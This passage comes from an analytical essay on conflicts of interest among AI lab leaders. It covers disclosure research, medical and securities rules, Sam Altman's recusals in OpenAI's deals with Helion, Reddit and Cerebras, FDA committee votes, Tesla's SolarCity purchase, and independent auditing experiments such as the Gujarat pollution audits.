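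### Why the results differ

| Study | What the audience had to go on | Could the audience ignore the claim? | Response to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cain and colleagues, coins | A ten-second look | Yes, but with little to put in its place | Discounted too little |
| Sah and colleagues, lotteries | Complete information | Yes, but usually in front of the adviser | Followed bad advice more often |
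| Kesselheim and colleagues, invented drugs | Medical training and a summary | Yes, by prescribing something else | Marked down strong and weak trials alike |
| John and colleagues, manuscripts | Expertise and the full manuscript | Yes, by recommending rejection | No detectable change |

Expertise alone doesn't explain the pattern, because the internists reacted strongly and the psychiatrists and journal reviewers didn't. Having an alternative helps only if people feel free to use it. The lottery players had a better option and turned it down. The coin guessers were free to ignore their advisers but had almost nothing else to rely on, which is closer to the position of someone reading about a model that only one venture can use.

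*Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) argues that disclosure looks most effective in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying. Readers of a lab's announcement seldom have such clear evidence of lying, and the people who wrote it may believe every word. *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue* (Sah, Malaviya and Thompson, 2018) found that disclosing a conflict could make a blogger seem more expert and more persuasive, though less so when readers thought carefully about the disclosure. "Our chief executive is an investor" could likewise suggest that someone well informed has faith in the company.

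None of these audiences received a rule for how much to discount a claim when an interest was disclosed. Suppose a lab reports that its model sped up a venture's research by 25%, and discloses that its chief executive owns 20% of the venture. Readers can use the size of the stake to decide how closely to examine the result, but they can't calculate a correction from it. If the lab also discloses that the 25% was the best of ten measures, and how much each measure varies by chance, readers can estimate how much of the reported gain is luck.

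### Registers of payments to doctors

Disclosure also works poorly when people leave things out. *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Propensity Score-Matched Studies* examined 283 authors of studies of drugs for inflammatory bowel disease and found that 116 had received relevant payments. Of these, 89 disclosed all their payments, 12 disclosed some, and 15 disclosed none. Nearly a quarter of those paid left something out, even though the field's disclosure rules are well known.

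US law no longer relies on doctors to disclose the payments they receive. Under the Physician Payments Sunshine Act, makers of drugs and medical devices report their payments to doctors every year, and the government publishes them. According to *Analysis of payments to GI physicians in the United States*, people initially thought voluntary disclosure would be enough, but studies found poor compliance. Before the national database existed, the news organization ProPublica collected seven companies' reports of their payments to doctors. Norris, Holmer and colleagues (2012) used these reports in *Characteristics of physicians receiving large payments from pharmaceutical companies* to check doctors' statements in papers.

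These registers work because the payer reports the payment, so a doctor who forgets or hides it can be found out. AI has no similar register, which is partly why Bak-Coleman and colleagues missed so many ties. A register for AI could require ventures to report any shares owned by leaders of the labs they deal with, including shares held through funds and trusts. This would reveal omissions, but readers would still have to work out whether a stake had affected a claim.

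### What existing rules require

Medicine and securities law have disclosure standards that a lab could copy. The standards differ in how large an interest has to be before it must be disclosed and in who is told.

| Standard | What people must disclose | Does it bind a private lab? |
|---|---|---|
| Medical journal editors' form | Authors' relevant financial ties in the past 36 months, with no minimum amount | Only if its staff submit a paper to a journal that uses the form |
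| US rule for federally funded health research (42 CFR Part 50, Subpart F) | Researchers' interests above $5,000 in a listed company, or any shares at all in a private one | Only if it takes funding the rule covers, such as an NIH grant |
| SEC rule on related-party transactions (Item 404 of Regulation S-K) | Deals above $120,000 in which a director, executive, owner of more than 5% or close relative has a material interest | Generally not until it files to sell securities to the public |

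More than 5,400 medical journals use the editors' form, according to John and colleagues. Authors use it to report shares, consulting, patents and travel, with instructions to "err on the side of full disclosure". But it covers only the authors' own interests, so if a lab's scientists write a paper about a venture and the chief executive isn't an author, they can fill in the form truthfully without mentioning the chief executive's stake. The form doesn't apply to an announcement on the lab's website.

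The federal rule is strictest about private companies, where researchers must report even a single share because its value is hard to determine. For listed companies, they must report an interest if the value of their shares plus the past year's payments exceeds $5,000. Researchers report to their own institution, which decides whether the interest could directly and significantly affect the research. If it could, the institution must manage the conflict and either publish the details or provide them within five business days of a request. The rule covers only people responsible for designing, conducting or reporting the research, so a chief executive who just approved a project might not be covered.

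The SEC's rule covers chief executives, but an interest doesn't count as material if it comes only from owning shares in the other company and all the insiders the rule covers together own less than 10% of it. Altman owns less than 1% of Stripe. If that stake were his only tie to Stripe, OpenAI could leave its dealings with Stripe out of this disclosure even if OpenAI were listed. His stake in Retro, about 14%, would probably count.

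Anthropic and SpaceX have filed to sell shares to the public, so the SEC's rule applies to them. None of the three standards automatically applies to a private lab that publishes a blog post about work it funded itself. The lab's directors will usually have to tell their board about an interest in a deal, but the public may never hear of it.

### A benchmark run by a vendor

One company has voluntarily gone well beyond these rules. Stenstrom, Vasantharajan and Sathianathan (2026) all work for Iterate.ai, which sells AI systems that do office work. Their paper, *IB²*, describes a benchmark for such systems and ranks eleven from other companies, several of them competitors.

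The researchers disclose that Iterate.ai funded the study and paid the full $245.99 in model costs, and that no vendor supplied free or discounted access. They left their own products out of the ranking but say a conflict remains because they built the test while working on those products. An Iterate.ai employee controlled the reserve of unseen questions, which the team used up. The ranked companies had no chance to respond before publication. Readers can't check the scores because the questions are private, and the researchers don't think their internal controls make up for this.

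The most useful part is a table of things that might have distorted the results. For many of them, it gives the likely direction and rough size of the error. For example, scores for reading documents are probably too high because the test packets are short and always contain the answer. The conflict statement doesn't mention whether the authors own shares in Iterate.ai. The medical editors' form would have required them to disclose any they owned.

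A disclosure this frank could make readers trust the scores more than they should. But it lists reasons for caution, and most of them would still apply unless someone else ran the test.

### A model disclosure

A disclosure could cover far more than OpenAI's note on Retro and still be short. In the invented example below, a lab called Larkfield AI and a venture called Tessamine Bio have announced that Larkfield's model improved an enzyme.

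> Dana Reyes, Larkfield's chief executive, first bought shares in Tessamine in March 2023 and now owns 18% of the company. Her shares were worth about $90 million at its last funding round, in June 2026, and Tessamine is raising money again. Tessamine's head of research proposed this project in January 2026, and Larkfield's head of science accepted it. Reyes knew about the project but took no part in that decision. Larkfield supplied a custom model and four engineers, which it values at $3 million. Tessamine did the laboratory work and owns the designs. Neither company paid the other. Scientists from both companies chose the main measure, enzyme activity after 24 hours, and registered it publicly on February 2, before the first test. The model produced 80 designs for each of three enzymes, and Tessamine tested all 240 on five measures. The best design for one enzyme was 12 times as active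 as the natural version in the first test and 9 times as active in a repeat. No design for the other two enzymes beat the natural version. Tessamine holds the raw data. It has published all 1,200 results and the sequence of the best design, but is withholding the other sequences until it has filed a patent application. Two Larkfield directors with no stake in Tessamine approved this announcement on September 9, and Reyes saw it afterward. Tessamine could ask Larkfield to remove trade secrets from it, but not results.

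The third paragraph is probably the most valuable. The 12-fold result was the best of 80, so luck probably helped it, and the 9-fold result from the repeat belongs in the headline. Readers also learn that the model failed on two of three enzymes, which an ordinary announcement could easily leave out. The passage about funding matters too, because a venture benefits most from an overstated claim just before investors set its price.

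Few people read to the end of an announcement, so Larkfield should also put one sentence about Reyes's 18% next to the main result. Someone other than Reyes should write both versions. The companies would have to start keeping records before the project began, since they can't preregister a measure after seeing which one came out best.

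## Testimony, votes and court rulings on recusal

In the invented Larkfield disclosure, the chief executive took no part in the decision to accept a project. Real deals involve many decisions, and a leader can sit out the last one after shaping all the others. In May 2026, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked Altman what recusal had meant in OpenAI's dealings with the fusion company Helion. Altman replied under oath that it covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms", according to GeekWire.

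### Helion

Helion plans to generate electricity by nuclear fusion, which no company has yet done commercially. Altman became its chairman in 2015, invested $375 million in 2021 and owned about a third of it when he testified.

Altman told the court that in late 2022 he had asked OpenAI's board to explore working with Helion and had vouched for it as a good deal, Reuters reports. In 2024 the companies signed an agreement that gave OpenAI a chance to buy power later. Altman said he was "recused from it on both sides" and didn't sign it. Most of the directors who heard his recommendation had left by then, but OpenAI's staff presumably still knew what their chief executive thought of Helion. He also testified that "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI went into securing energy and computing power, and for years he did this while chairing Helion, which hoped to sell electricity.

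A bigger test of recusal came when Altman proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in Helion. The proposal valued Helion at around $35 billion, over six times its earlier valuation, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO* (2026), which relays reporting by The Wall Street Journal. Helion was running low on cash and had fallen behind on a promised technical demonstration. At $35 billion, Altman's stake would have been worth more than $10 billion on paper, up from about $1.65 billion.

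Altman stayed out of the formal decision, and OpenAI declined to invest. This is the best evidence that OpenAI's process can work. The refusal also looks wise. *Fusion power startup Helion valued at $15.5B in $465M funding round* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Helion raised $465 million in June 2026 at a valuation of $15.5 billion. At that price, the shares OpenAI would have bought for $500 million would have been worth about $220 million.

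Some employees who reviewed the proposal doubted Helion's technology, and some avoided the internal channel set up to discuss it because they feared their messages might end up in court. If skeptics keep quiet, the directors who make the decision will see an overly favorable record, even if the leader is recused at the end and never speaks to them.

OpenAI made another agreement with Helion, for the right to buy up to 50 gigawatts of power by 2035. Altman testified that he knew of an agreement in March 2026 but not its details. Outlook Business' *Sam Altman Steps Down from Helion Energy Board* reports that he left Helion's board that month to avoid a conflict. He kept his shares, so he still had a financial reason to favor Helion, though he no longer had a director's duty to act in its interest. At Merge Labs, he reportedly has a board seat but no shares.

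Helion has mentioned the power contract to prospective investors, so Altman can profit from it even if OpenAI never buys any electricity. In October the US government planned to invest $175 million in Helion, according to Stenlund (2026) in *USA går in med miljarder i Sam Altmans kärnfusionsbolag*. That plan is some independent support for Helion's prospects, but not for the terms of its contract with OpenAI.

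### Reddit

In May 2024 OpenAI agreed to pay for content from Reddit, in a deal that GeekWire puts at $200 million. Altman's holdings in Reddit had been worth more than $600 million when Reddit went public two months earlier. Molo accused him of leading the negotiations despite an "obvious conflict".

Altman answered that the deal came out of mediation under threat of legal action, and that the board asked him to take part because he had the most context. He said that the board would approve any final terms and that other people were in the room with him. He called this a "well-discussed standard corporate recusal".

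His description fits a safeguard in which a conflicted person negotiates under supervision and others approve the result, whereas most people would take recusal to mean that he stayed out of the talks. Supervised negotiation can be sensible when the person knows things nobody else does, but it protects the lab less than keeping him out, because directors can reject a bad price but can't easily tell whether someone else would have obtained a better one.

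In announcing the deal, OpenAI disclosed that Altman was a shareholder and said that the chief operating officer had led the partnership and the independent board had approved it. This may be accurate, since the chief operating officer could have led the work while Altman joined the talks. But a reader would have been unlikely to guess from the announcement that Altman had taken part in the negotiations.

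Reddit's shares rose by about 10% after the announcement. A $600 million stake would have gained about $60 million from that, far more than Altman could have made by slightly raising the contract's price. He had sold his shares by the end of 2025, which removed the conflict only from later dealings.

### Cerebras

Cerebras makes chips for running AI models quickly. OpenAI's contract with the company is worth $10 billion according to questioning in court, and $20 billion according to Axios' *Inside Cerebras' IPO filing* (2026). Altman's stake in Cerebras was worth $3.2 million at the end of 2025 and about $16 million at the company's stock market debut price in May, according to *Cerebras IPO Winners Include Foundation, Benchmark—and OpenAI*.

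Altman's stake in Cerebras gives him little reason to want OpenAI to overpay. According to the same article, the Cerebras chief executive's 5.5% stake is worth $1.9 billion, which implies the company is worth about $35 billion. Altman's share is therefore about 0.05%, so he would gain less than $50,000 if OpenAI overpaid Cerebras by $100 million, compared with around $30 million if it overpaid Helion by the same amount.

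OpenAI's own interest in Cerebras is far larger. It lent the company $1 billion and can earn a stake of roughly 10%. Part of that stake depends on OpenAI's orders and part on Cerebras keeping a valuation of about $40 billion, so OpenAI has a direct reason to want the share price to stay high. The Information's *OpenAI Is Making Billions Just by Promising to Buy From Suppliers* reports that Altman appeared in a promotional video for the share sale and called the chips "the best high-speed inference offering in the world right now".

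In late September 2026, Cerebras shares lost roughly 20% in a week after investors learned that OpenAI was using Nvidia's chips for a new high-speed service. On Friday, October 2, Altman wrote on X that Cerebras was "a close partner". The shares rose as much as 9.5% on Monday, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Called Cerebras a 'Close Partner.' Its Stock Surged* (2026).

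Some of that rise might have happened anyway after such a steep fall. At the May price, a 9.5% gain would add about $1.5 million to Altman's holding and nearly $100 million to a 3% stake owned by OpenAI. A colleague with no shares who made the statement instead would still have been speaking for a company with a great deal to gain. Disclosure would have been more useful than recusal. The post didn't mention either stake, or whether OpenAI planned to buy fewer chips.

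### The stages of a deal

Altman's definition of recusal covers only one of the stages at which a leader can influence a deal.

| Stage | Helion | Reddit | Cerebras |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposing | Altman recommended the company in 2022 and later proposed an investment | The deal came out of mediation | Not public |
| Negotiating | Altman says he was recused from the 2024 agreement | Altman took part at the board's request | Not public |
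| Staffing | Employees reviewed their chief executive's proposal | Other people joined Altman in the talks | Not public |
| Approving | Altman recused himself | The board approved the terms | Not public |
| Speaking publicly | Helion cites the contract to investors | OpenAI disclosed Altman's shareholding | Altman praised the company in a video and on X |

The power to choose which proposals reach the board is easy to underestimate. Suppose a lab picks one of ten equally good suppliers at random and proposes it to a board that approves half of all proposals. Each supplier has a 5% chance of a contract. If the chief executive always proposes the supplier he partly owns, its chance rises to 50%, even though the directors are impartial and he leaves the room when they vote. The directors could reduce this advantage by asking to see competing offers.

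Staff write the analysis the board reads, and if they report to the leader, they will probably know which answer he wants. A lab could have them report to an independent director during the project.

US law sets a stricter standard for federal officials. An official with a financial interest in a matter may not take part in it "personally and substantially", which includes giving advice or making a recommendation. Vouching for Helion would have counted as participation. The law also counts a spouse's financial interests, which would have mattered when Altman approached the rocket company Stoke Space in 2025 about a takeover by OpenAI. Business Today reports that his husband had invested in Stoke through their family office. People close to OpenAI said the talks were no longer active.

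A strict recusal rule may cause a lab to miss a good deal or negotiate a worse one, because the leader may be the only person who knows both companies well. The lab can get most of the benefit of that knowledge by letting the leader answer written questions and keeping the answers on file.

### When colleagues have stakes too

When a chief executive steps aside from a decision, the next in line usually makes it. At OpenAI, that could be its president, Greg Brockman, who testified that he owned shares in both Helion and Cerebras. He held the Cerebras shares at various times when OpenAI was discussing whether to buy the company, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Co-Founder Has $30 Billion Stake, Deep Ties to Altman* (2026).

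Brockman also has a financial tie to Altman himself. In 2017 Altman gave him a share of the Altman family office, worth $10 million at the time. That year, an adviser to Musk wrote in an email that Brockman might have "greater allegiance" to Altman as a result. When Musk's lawyer asked Brockman about his loyalty to Altman, Brockman answered, "I don't know I would say it quite like that."

Brockman's conflict looks less serious under the formula for two stakes than it does from a list of his holdings. He owns about 3.5% of OpenAI but only about 0.04% of Cerebras, a stake worth about $14 million in May. If OpenAI overpaid Cerebras by $100 million, he would lose about $3.5 million and gain about $40,000, so he has a strong financial reason to resist. The formula doesn't account for loyalty, though, and outsiders don't know how much he would gain through the family office.

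The board has similar problems. Cerebras lists Adam D'Angelo, an OpenAI director, among its investors, according to a Sacramento Bee article carried by ArcaMax. Taylor, the chair, runs Sierra. Altman heads both the foundation and the company it controls, and when Molo asked him whether he could fire himself, he said, "I have no present intent of doing so" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

OpenAI argues that it knew about these interests and managed them. Altman testified that he had fully disclosed his conflicts and recused himself where appropriate. Taylor called him "transparent" in court, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's personal investments face political scrutiny ahead of OpenAI's planned IPO*. In March 2024, four months after the previous board briefly fired Altman, OpenAI announced a stronger conflict-of-interest policy, a whistleblower hotline and new board committees.

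These are sensible steps, but OpenAI hasn't published the policy. Outsiders don't know whether it covers proposals and negotiations, whether a director with shares in a supplier may vote, or who takes over when several leaders have ties. For each deal, the board could record which directors had no interest in either company and no financial tie to the conflicted leader, and let only those directors decide. If too few directors qualified, the board could appoint someone from outside.

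### The inquiries and the verdict

Several public bodies have asked how OpenAI reviews conflicts of interest. In a letter dated May 8, 2026, the House Oversight Committee requested a briefing on the board committee that reviews conflicts, along with OpenAI's conflict policies and related documents going back to 2015. The deadline was May 22, and OpenAI's answer doesn't seem to be public.

On May 12, ten Republican state attorneys general asked the SEC to scrutinize OpenAI's filings for a stock market listing. Their letter, which draws on press reports, accuses Altman of "a history of self-dealing and serious conflicts of interest" (West Virginia Attorney General's *Attorney General McCuskey, coalition of AGs urge SEC to review OpenAI*). They argue that state pension funds would become "forced buyers" of the shares because the funds hold pooled investments that would include OpenAI (Bloomberg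 Law's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI's Public Offering* (2026)). The SEC declined to comment.

Two weeks later EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 advocacy groups, asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to investigate the Cerebras contract. Hoodline's *OpenAI Bosses Face Sacramento Heat Over Cerebras Chip Ties* (2026) says the request relied on state rules about self-dealing at nonprofits. Bonta has more leverage than the other officials because his office helped set the terms of OpenAI's restructuring, but it isn't clear whether he has opened an investigation.

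The trial settled none of these questions, because the jury found that Musk had sued too late. The nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours, and the judge then dismissed the case (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). Musk said he would appeal (KTVU, *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*, 2026). His claims were in any case more about OpenAI's change from a nonprofit than about any single deal.

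If OpenAI listed on the stock market, it would have to disclose more about these deals, because the SEC's rule on related-party transactions would then apply. OpenAI has filed confidentially, so the SEC's staff may already have a draft account of them. But in September Altman ruled out a listing in 2026. *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026* (Stan, 2026) reports that he gave safety as the reason, whereas earlier accounts had cited the company's valuation and readiness. The delay postpones public disclosure, though nothing suggests that he wanted to avoid it.

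### Votes on drug advisory committees

The FDA asks committees of outside experts to vote on whether it should approve new drugs. Many of the best experts have worked for the manufacturers, so the agency has long had to decide whom to exclude. The votes and the experts' interests are public, so researchers can compare them.

*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at Food and Drug Administration Drug Advisory Committee Meetings* (Lurie, Almeida and colleagues, 2006) covers 221 meetings from 2001 to 2004. At least one voting participant disclosed a conflict in 73% of the meetings, but only 1% of committee members were recused. The researchers found a weak link between some kinds of conflict and votes. Removing the votes of everyone with a conflict didn't change the outcome at any meeting they studied.

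This is reassuring about committees but less so about lab leaders. Suppose three members of a 12-person committee have a conflict that raises their chance of voting for a drug from 50% to 60%. On average, the drug gets only 0.3 extra votes, which will seldom change a majority. A chief executive who decides alone has no colleagues to outvote him, so the same conflict raises the chance of approval itself from 50% to 60%. The calculation by Lurie and colleagues also removes only the conflicted members' votes, so it would miss any influence they had on how others voted.

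Pham-Kanter's *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (2014) used more data, covering nearly 1,400 voting members from 1997 to 2011, and distinguished between types of ties. Members whose only financial interest was in the company whose drug was under review were more likely to vote for it than members without ties, with an odds ratio of 1.49. The odds ratio was 4.97 for members who served on an advisory board only for that company. If a member without ties had an even chance of voting yes, these ratios would imply chances of about 60% and 83%. Members who also had ties to competing companies showed no such tendency.

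As with trial investigators' ties, the causation may run the other way. Still, the study is a reason to worry more about a leader with one large stake in a field than about one with small stakes in several competing companies. It also suggests that boards should look at close advisory roles as well as shares, because those roles had the strongest link with votes.

### Tesla's purchase of SolarCity

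Courts have examined in detail what happens when a leader recuses himself from only parts of a deal. In 2016 Tesla agreed to buy SolarCity, a solar panel company, for about $2.6 billion in shares. Musk chaired both companies and owned about 22% of each, and two of his cousins ran SolarCity, which was short of cash. Tesla's board didn't set up an independent committee to handle the purchase. Musk stayed out of some discussions and votes, but he had repeatedly pitched the deal to the board, and he spoke with Tesla's bankers about it.

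Shareholders sued, and the Delaware Court of Chancery applied its strictest test, entire fairness, which required Musk to show that both the process and the price were fair. In April 2022 the judge, Joseph Slights, ruled for him. Slights wrote that Musk "was more involved in the process than a conflicted fiduciary should be", and that the board hadn't fully dealt with other directors' conflicts. But he found that the directors had examined the deal seriously, that an independent director, Robyn Denholm, had led the work, and that the price was fair. The board had lowered its offer after advisers found problems with SolarCity's finances. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the ruling in June 2023.

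The formula for two stakes supports part of Musk's case. With nearly equal shares in both companies, he would have gained almost nothing if Tesla had overpaid. But he had other reasons to want the deal. A collapse of SolarCity would have hurt his relatives, his reputation and SpaceX, which had bought SolarCity's bonds.

The case is good evidence that a flawed recusal can end in a fair deal, but it also shows that the flaws can lead to long and expensive litigation. Musk spent years defending a purchase that an independent committee might have made much easier to defend, and the other directors settled for $60 million, which insurers paid.

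The judges could assess the price because SolarCity's shares traded every day, its accounts were public and several banks had valued it. A court would have much less evidence of value if a lab gave its leader's venture a custom model in return for laboratory work. It would have to rely more on how the deal was approved, and a partial recusal would look worse.

### Delaware's new rules for conflicted deals

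Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are both incorporated, has since made such lawsuits harder to win. Until 2025, a company that wanted to avoid the entire fairness test for a deal with a controlling shareholder generally needed approval from both an independent committee and the other shareholders. The Delaware Supreme Court confirmed this in a 2024 case about the dating company Match Group. A law signed in March 2025 made either approval enough, except when the controlling shareholder is taking the company private.

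Altman isn't a controlling shareholder of OpenAI, so the rules for directors and officers are more relevant to him. If a director or officer has an interest in a deal, approval by a majority of the disinterested directors now protects the deal, as long as they act in good faith and without gross negligence. If most of the board has an interest, a committee of at least two disinterested directors must approve or recommend the deal.

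The directors must also know the material facts, which by law include any part the interested person played in initiating, negotiating or approving the deal. The statute doesn't forbid the leader to suggest a contract with Helion, but a lab that wanted this protection for the contract would have to make sure the directors knew who had first suggested it.

Supporters of the new law argued that the old rules were unpredictable and driving companies to other states, as Tesla's move to Texas seemed to show. Critics replied that the law favors powerful insiders, partly because it also limits which internal records shareholders can demand before they sue. Those records are often how outsiders learn that a recusal was incomplete.

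The protection applies only to deals that someone puts before the directors, and a custom model classed as research may never reach them. A lab could close this gap by requiring board approval whenever it gives anything of value to a company in which a leader has a stake, even if no money changes hands.

### The death of Jesse Gelsinger

Medicine adopted stronger rules after a patient died. In September 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, who was 18, volunteered for a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. He had a mild form of a liver disorder, which he controlled with diet and drugs. The trial was meant to test safety, not to treat him. The virus that carried the gene set off a massive immune reaction, and he died four days later.

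James Wilson, who directed the university's gene therapy institute, had founded Genovo, a company that paid for part of the institute's research and had rights to its discoveries. He and the university both held shares in the company. FDA investigators found that the researchers had treated Gelsinger although a test result put him outside the trial's limits, and that they hadn't properly reported serious side effects in earlier patients. Wilson denied that money had influenced the work, and nobody proved that it had.

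The university had reviewed Wilson's shares years earlier and allowed the arrangement with conditions. After the death, many people in the field concluded that managing such an interest wasn't enough when patients' lives were at risk. In 2000 the American Society of Gene Therapy told researchers who select and treat patients in a trial not to own shares in the company sponsoring it.

In *Protecting Subjects, Preserving Trust, Promoting Progress* (2001), the Association of American Medical Colleges recommended that universities bar anyone with a significant financial interest in a study of human subjects from conducting it, unless the researcher shows compelling circumstances, such as skills that nobody else has. The researcher therefore has to justify an exception, whereas under ordinary conflict management somebody else has to justify a restriction.

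The rule can keep the person who best understands a treatment away from its first patients, when that knowledge is most valuable. It may also lead inventors to leave universities for companies, where such rules often don't apply. These drawbacks seem acceptable where a mistake could kill someone.

A lab could adopt the same presumption for safety judgments. A leader with a significant stake in a venture would have no say in classifying, testing or approving any model meant for it, unless directors without a stake recorded a compelling reason for an exception. Exceptions should be rare, because a chief executive hardly ever has a technical skill that the safety staff lack.

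### Memorial Sloan Kettering and Paige.AI

A case at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a New York cancer hospital, is closer to what labs do, because the hospital gave a company founded by insiders access to something valuable. In 2018 The New York Times and ProPublica reported that the hospital had given a start-up called Paige.AI exclusive rights to use its archive of about 25 million tissue slides for AI. The company's three founders were insiders, including the head of pathology and a member of the hospital's board. Other board members had invested in it, and the hospital owned shares.

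Pathologists at the hospital objected that a few insiders would profit from decades of other people's work. Like early access to a model, the archive had no obvious market price. The hospital hadn't offered it openly to other companies, so nobody could show what those companies would have paid. The head of pathology said he would give up his shares.

The hospital was already under pressure because its chief medical officer had failed to disclose drug company payments in many papers. It hired a law firm to review its practices and then barred senior executives from the boards of for-profit health care companies. It also restricted board members' investments in start-ups that came out of the hospital.

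These rules address the stake before any particular decision comes up, but they have drawbacks. The hospital's chief executive gave up a seat on the board of Merck, a large drug company, where he could have learned about treatments in development. Start-ups lost potential investors who understood the science, and some board members may have been less willing to serve.

Paige.AI's technology had merit despite the conflict. In 2021 the FDA authorized its software for helping pathologists find prostate cancer, the first AI product of its kind. The insiders' advantage was worth less than critics had feared. In 2025 the health technology company Tempus bought Paige for about $81 million, much less than investors had put in.

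### The price of divestment

Selling a stake removes the financial interest at every stage of a deal, so nobody has to work out what recusal covers or trace who proposed what. But selling can be expensive, and the expense varies greatly between stakes.

If Altman paid $180 million for his entire Retro stake and sold it for the $258 million that Reuters reported, he would owe about $19 million in federal tax on the gain, at the top rate of 23.8%. If he sold a Helion stake worth $4 billion, the federal tax would be more than $850 million. US officials who must sell shares to take a government job can postpone this tax by moving the money into diversified funds or government bonds, but lab leaders do not have that option.

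Shares in private companies are also hard to sell. Buyers may demand a discount, the company may have to approve the sale, and other investors may see the main backer's exit as a bad sign, which could lead a young venture to lose its next funding round. Business Today reports that Altman has pledged start-up shares as security for a credit line from JPMorgan, so he might have to repay loans before he could sell some of them. That debt could also make the conflict worse, because the bank may ask for more security if the shares fall in value.

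A blind trust, in which a manager buys and sells without telling the owner, works poorly here because the leader knows what went into the trust and the manager may be unable to sell those assets for years. The leader could instead promise any future gain to a charity that he doesn't control. He would keep his original investment but no longer profit from a favorable announcement.

A leader should sell their stake either before the project begins or after someone outside has checked the result, so that they don't profit from an exaggerated result.

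In 2005, after reports that its scientists had taken large consulting fees from drug companies, the US National Institutes of Health banned such consulting and announced that thousands of employees would have to sell or limit their drug company shares. Many protested that the rule would drive good people away and covered staff with no power over the companies. Within months the agency limited the forced sales to about 200 senior officials and their immediate families, but kept the ban on consulting.

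A lab could similarly limit a divestment rule to the few employees who can decide which venture gets a custom model or whether it needs a safety review, and to companies that the lab supplies with models, staff or money. Under that rule, divesting from Retro first would cost Altman much less than starting with Helion.

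## Experiments and practice in independent evaluation

A leader who keeps a stake in a company can still let outsiders check the results. But companies usually choose and pay their auditors, so an auditor who wants more work has a reason to be lenient. Economists tested a remedy for this in the Indian state of Gujarat.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996 Gujarat has required many highly polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who measured pollution in three seasons and reported to the state regulator. An auditor could lose certification for a false report. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, and a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, would cost around 40,000, so some auditors probably weren't taking all the measurements.

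Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change the system for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. The experiment ran for two years and had four parts:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work.
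- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these rechecks. It ranged from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

The researchers also had some of the plants under the old audit system rechecked. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but the rechecks showed that 59% did. Most of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, low enough to show compliance but not so low as to look implausible.

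| | Ordinary system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |
| Auditors' particle readings at 75% to 100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Rechecked particle readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Average gap between audit and recheck, in standard deviations | −0.30 | −0.09 |

The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants under the reformed one. The reform therefore changed how auditors behaved, and didn't just attract more honest ones.

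The factories also cut pollution, which about six months after the last audits averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed plants than at the others. Nearly all the drop was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The size of the drop also depends on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11 standard deviations.

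Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't separate the effects of random assignment, the central pool, the rechecks and the pay. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy bonuses began, which is some evidence that the bonuses had an effect, but they didn't randomize that change. They also argue that the parts depend on one another. Without rechecks, for example, an auditor could take the higher fee and keep inventing readings. A lab that adopted only the central pool couldn't cite the Gujarat experiment as proof that it would work.

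The researchers tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced $7,300 in benefits. According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, the regulator extended random assignment to the whole state in 2015, using software that gives auditors and officials no choice in the assignments.

The method suits some AI claims better than others. A second team can repeat a chimney measurement or a count of stem cell markers, but a judgment that a model is safe enough to release is much harder to recheck.

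### Who pays for credit ratings

Credit rating agencies grade how likely borrowers are to repay their bonds. Moody's switched from charging investors for its ratings to charging the companies that issue the bonds in 1970, and S&P did the same in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P switched, its ratings rose until the gap disappeared. They rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better grade.

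Higher ratings aren't necessarily less accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that agencies became relatively better at predicting defaults after they began charging issuers. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) presents preliminary evidence that ratings paid for by investors can also be biased, in favor of those investors' interests. Still, issuer-paid ratings have failed seriously. *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025) notes that both S&P and Moody's settled with the US government over inflated ratings they gave mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis.

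Another study of Moody's is closer to the case of a lab leader with an outside stake. After Moody's listed its shares in 2000, two investment firms, Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors, together owned about 23.5% of it. They also owned stakes in companies whose bonds Moody's rated. Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2017), in *Large shareholders and credit ratings*, found that Moody's rated these companies' bonds more favorably than its competitors did.

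A working version of the study, Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou's *Does it matter who owns Moody's?* (2015), puts the difference at almost half a step on the rating scale. Moody's was also 71 days slower than S&P to make the same downgrade. The researchers found no such favoritism before the listing, so the favoritism probably doesn't just reflect the kind of company these investors like. Moody's told the Financial Times that the share ownership had "absolutely no bearing" on its ratings.

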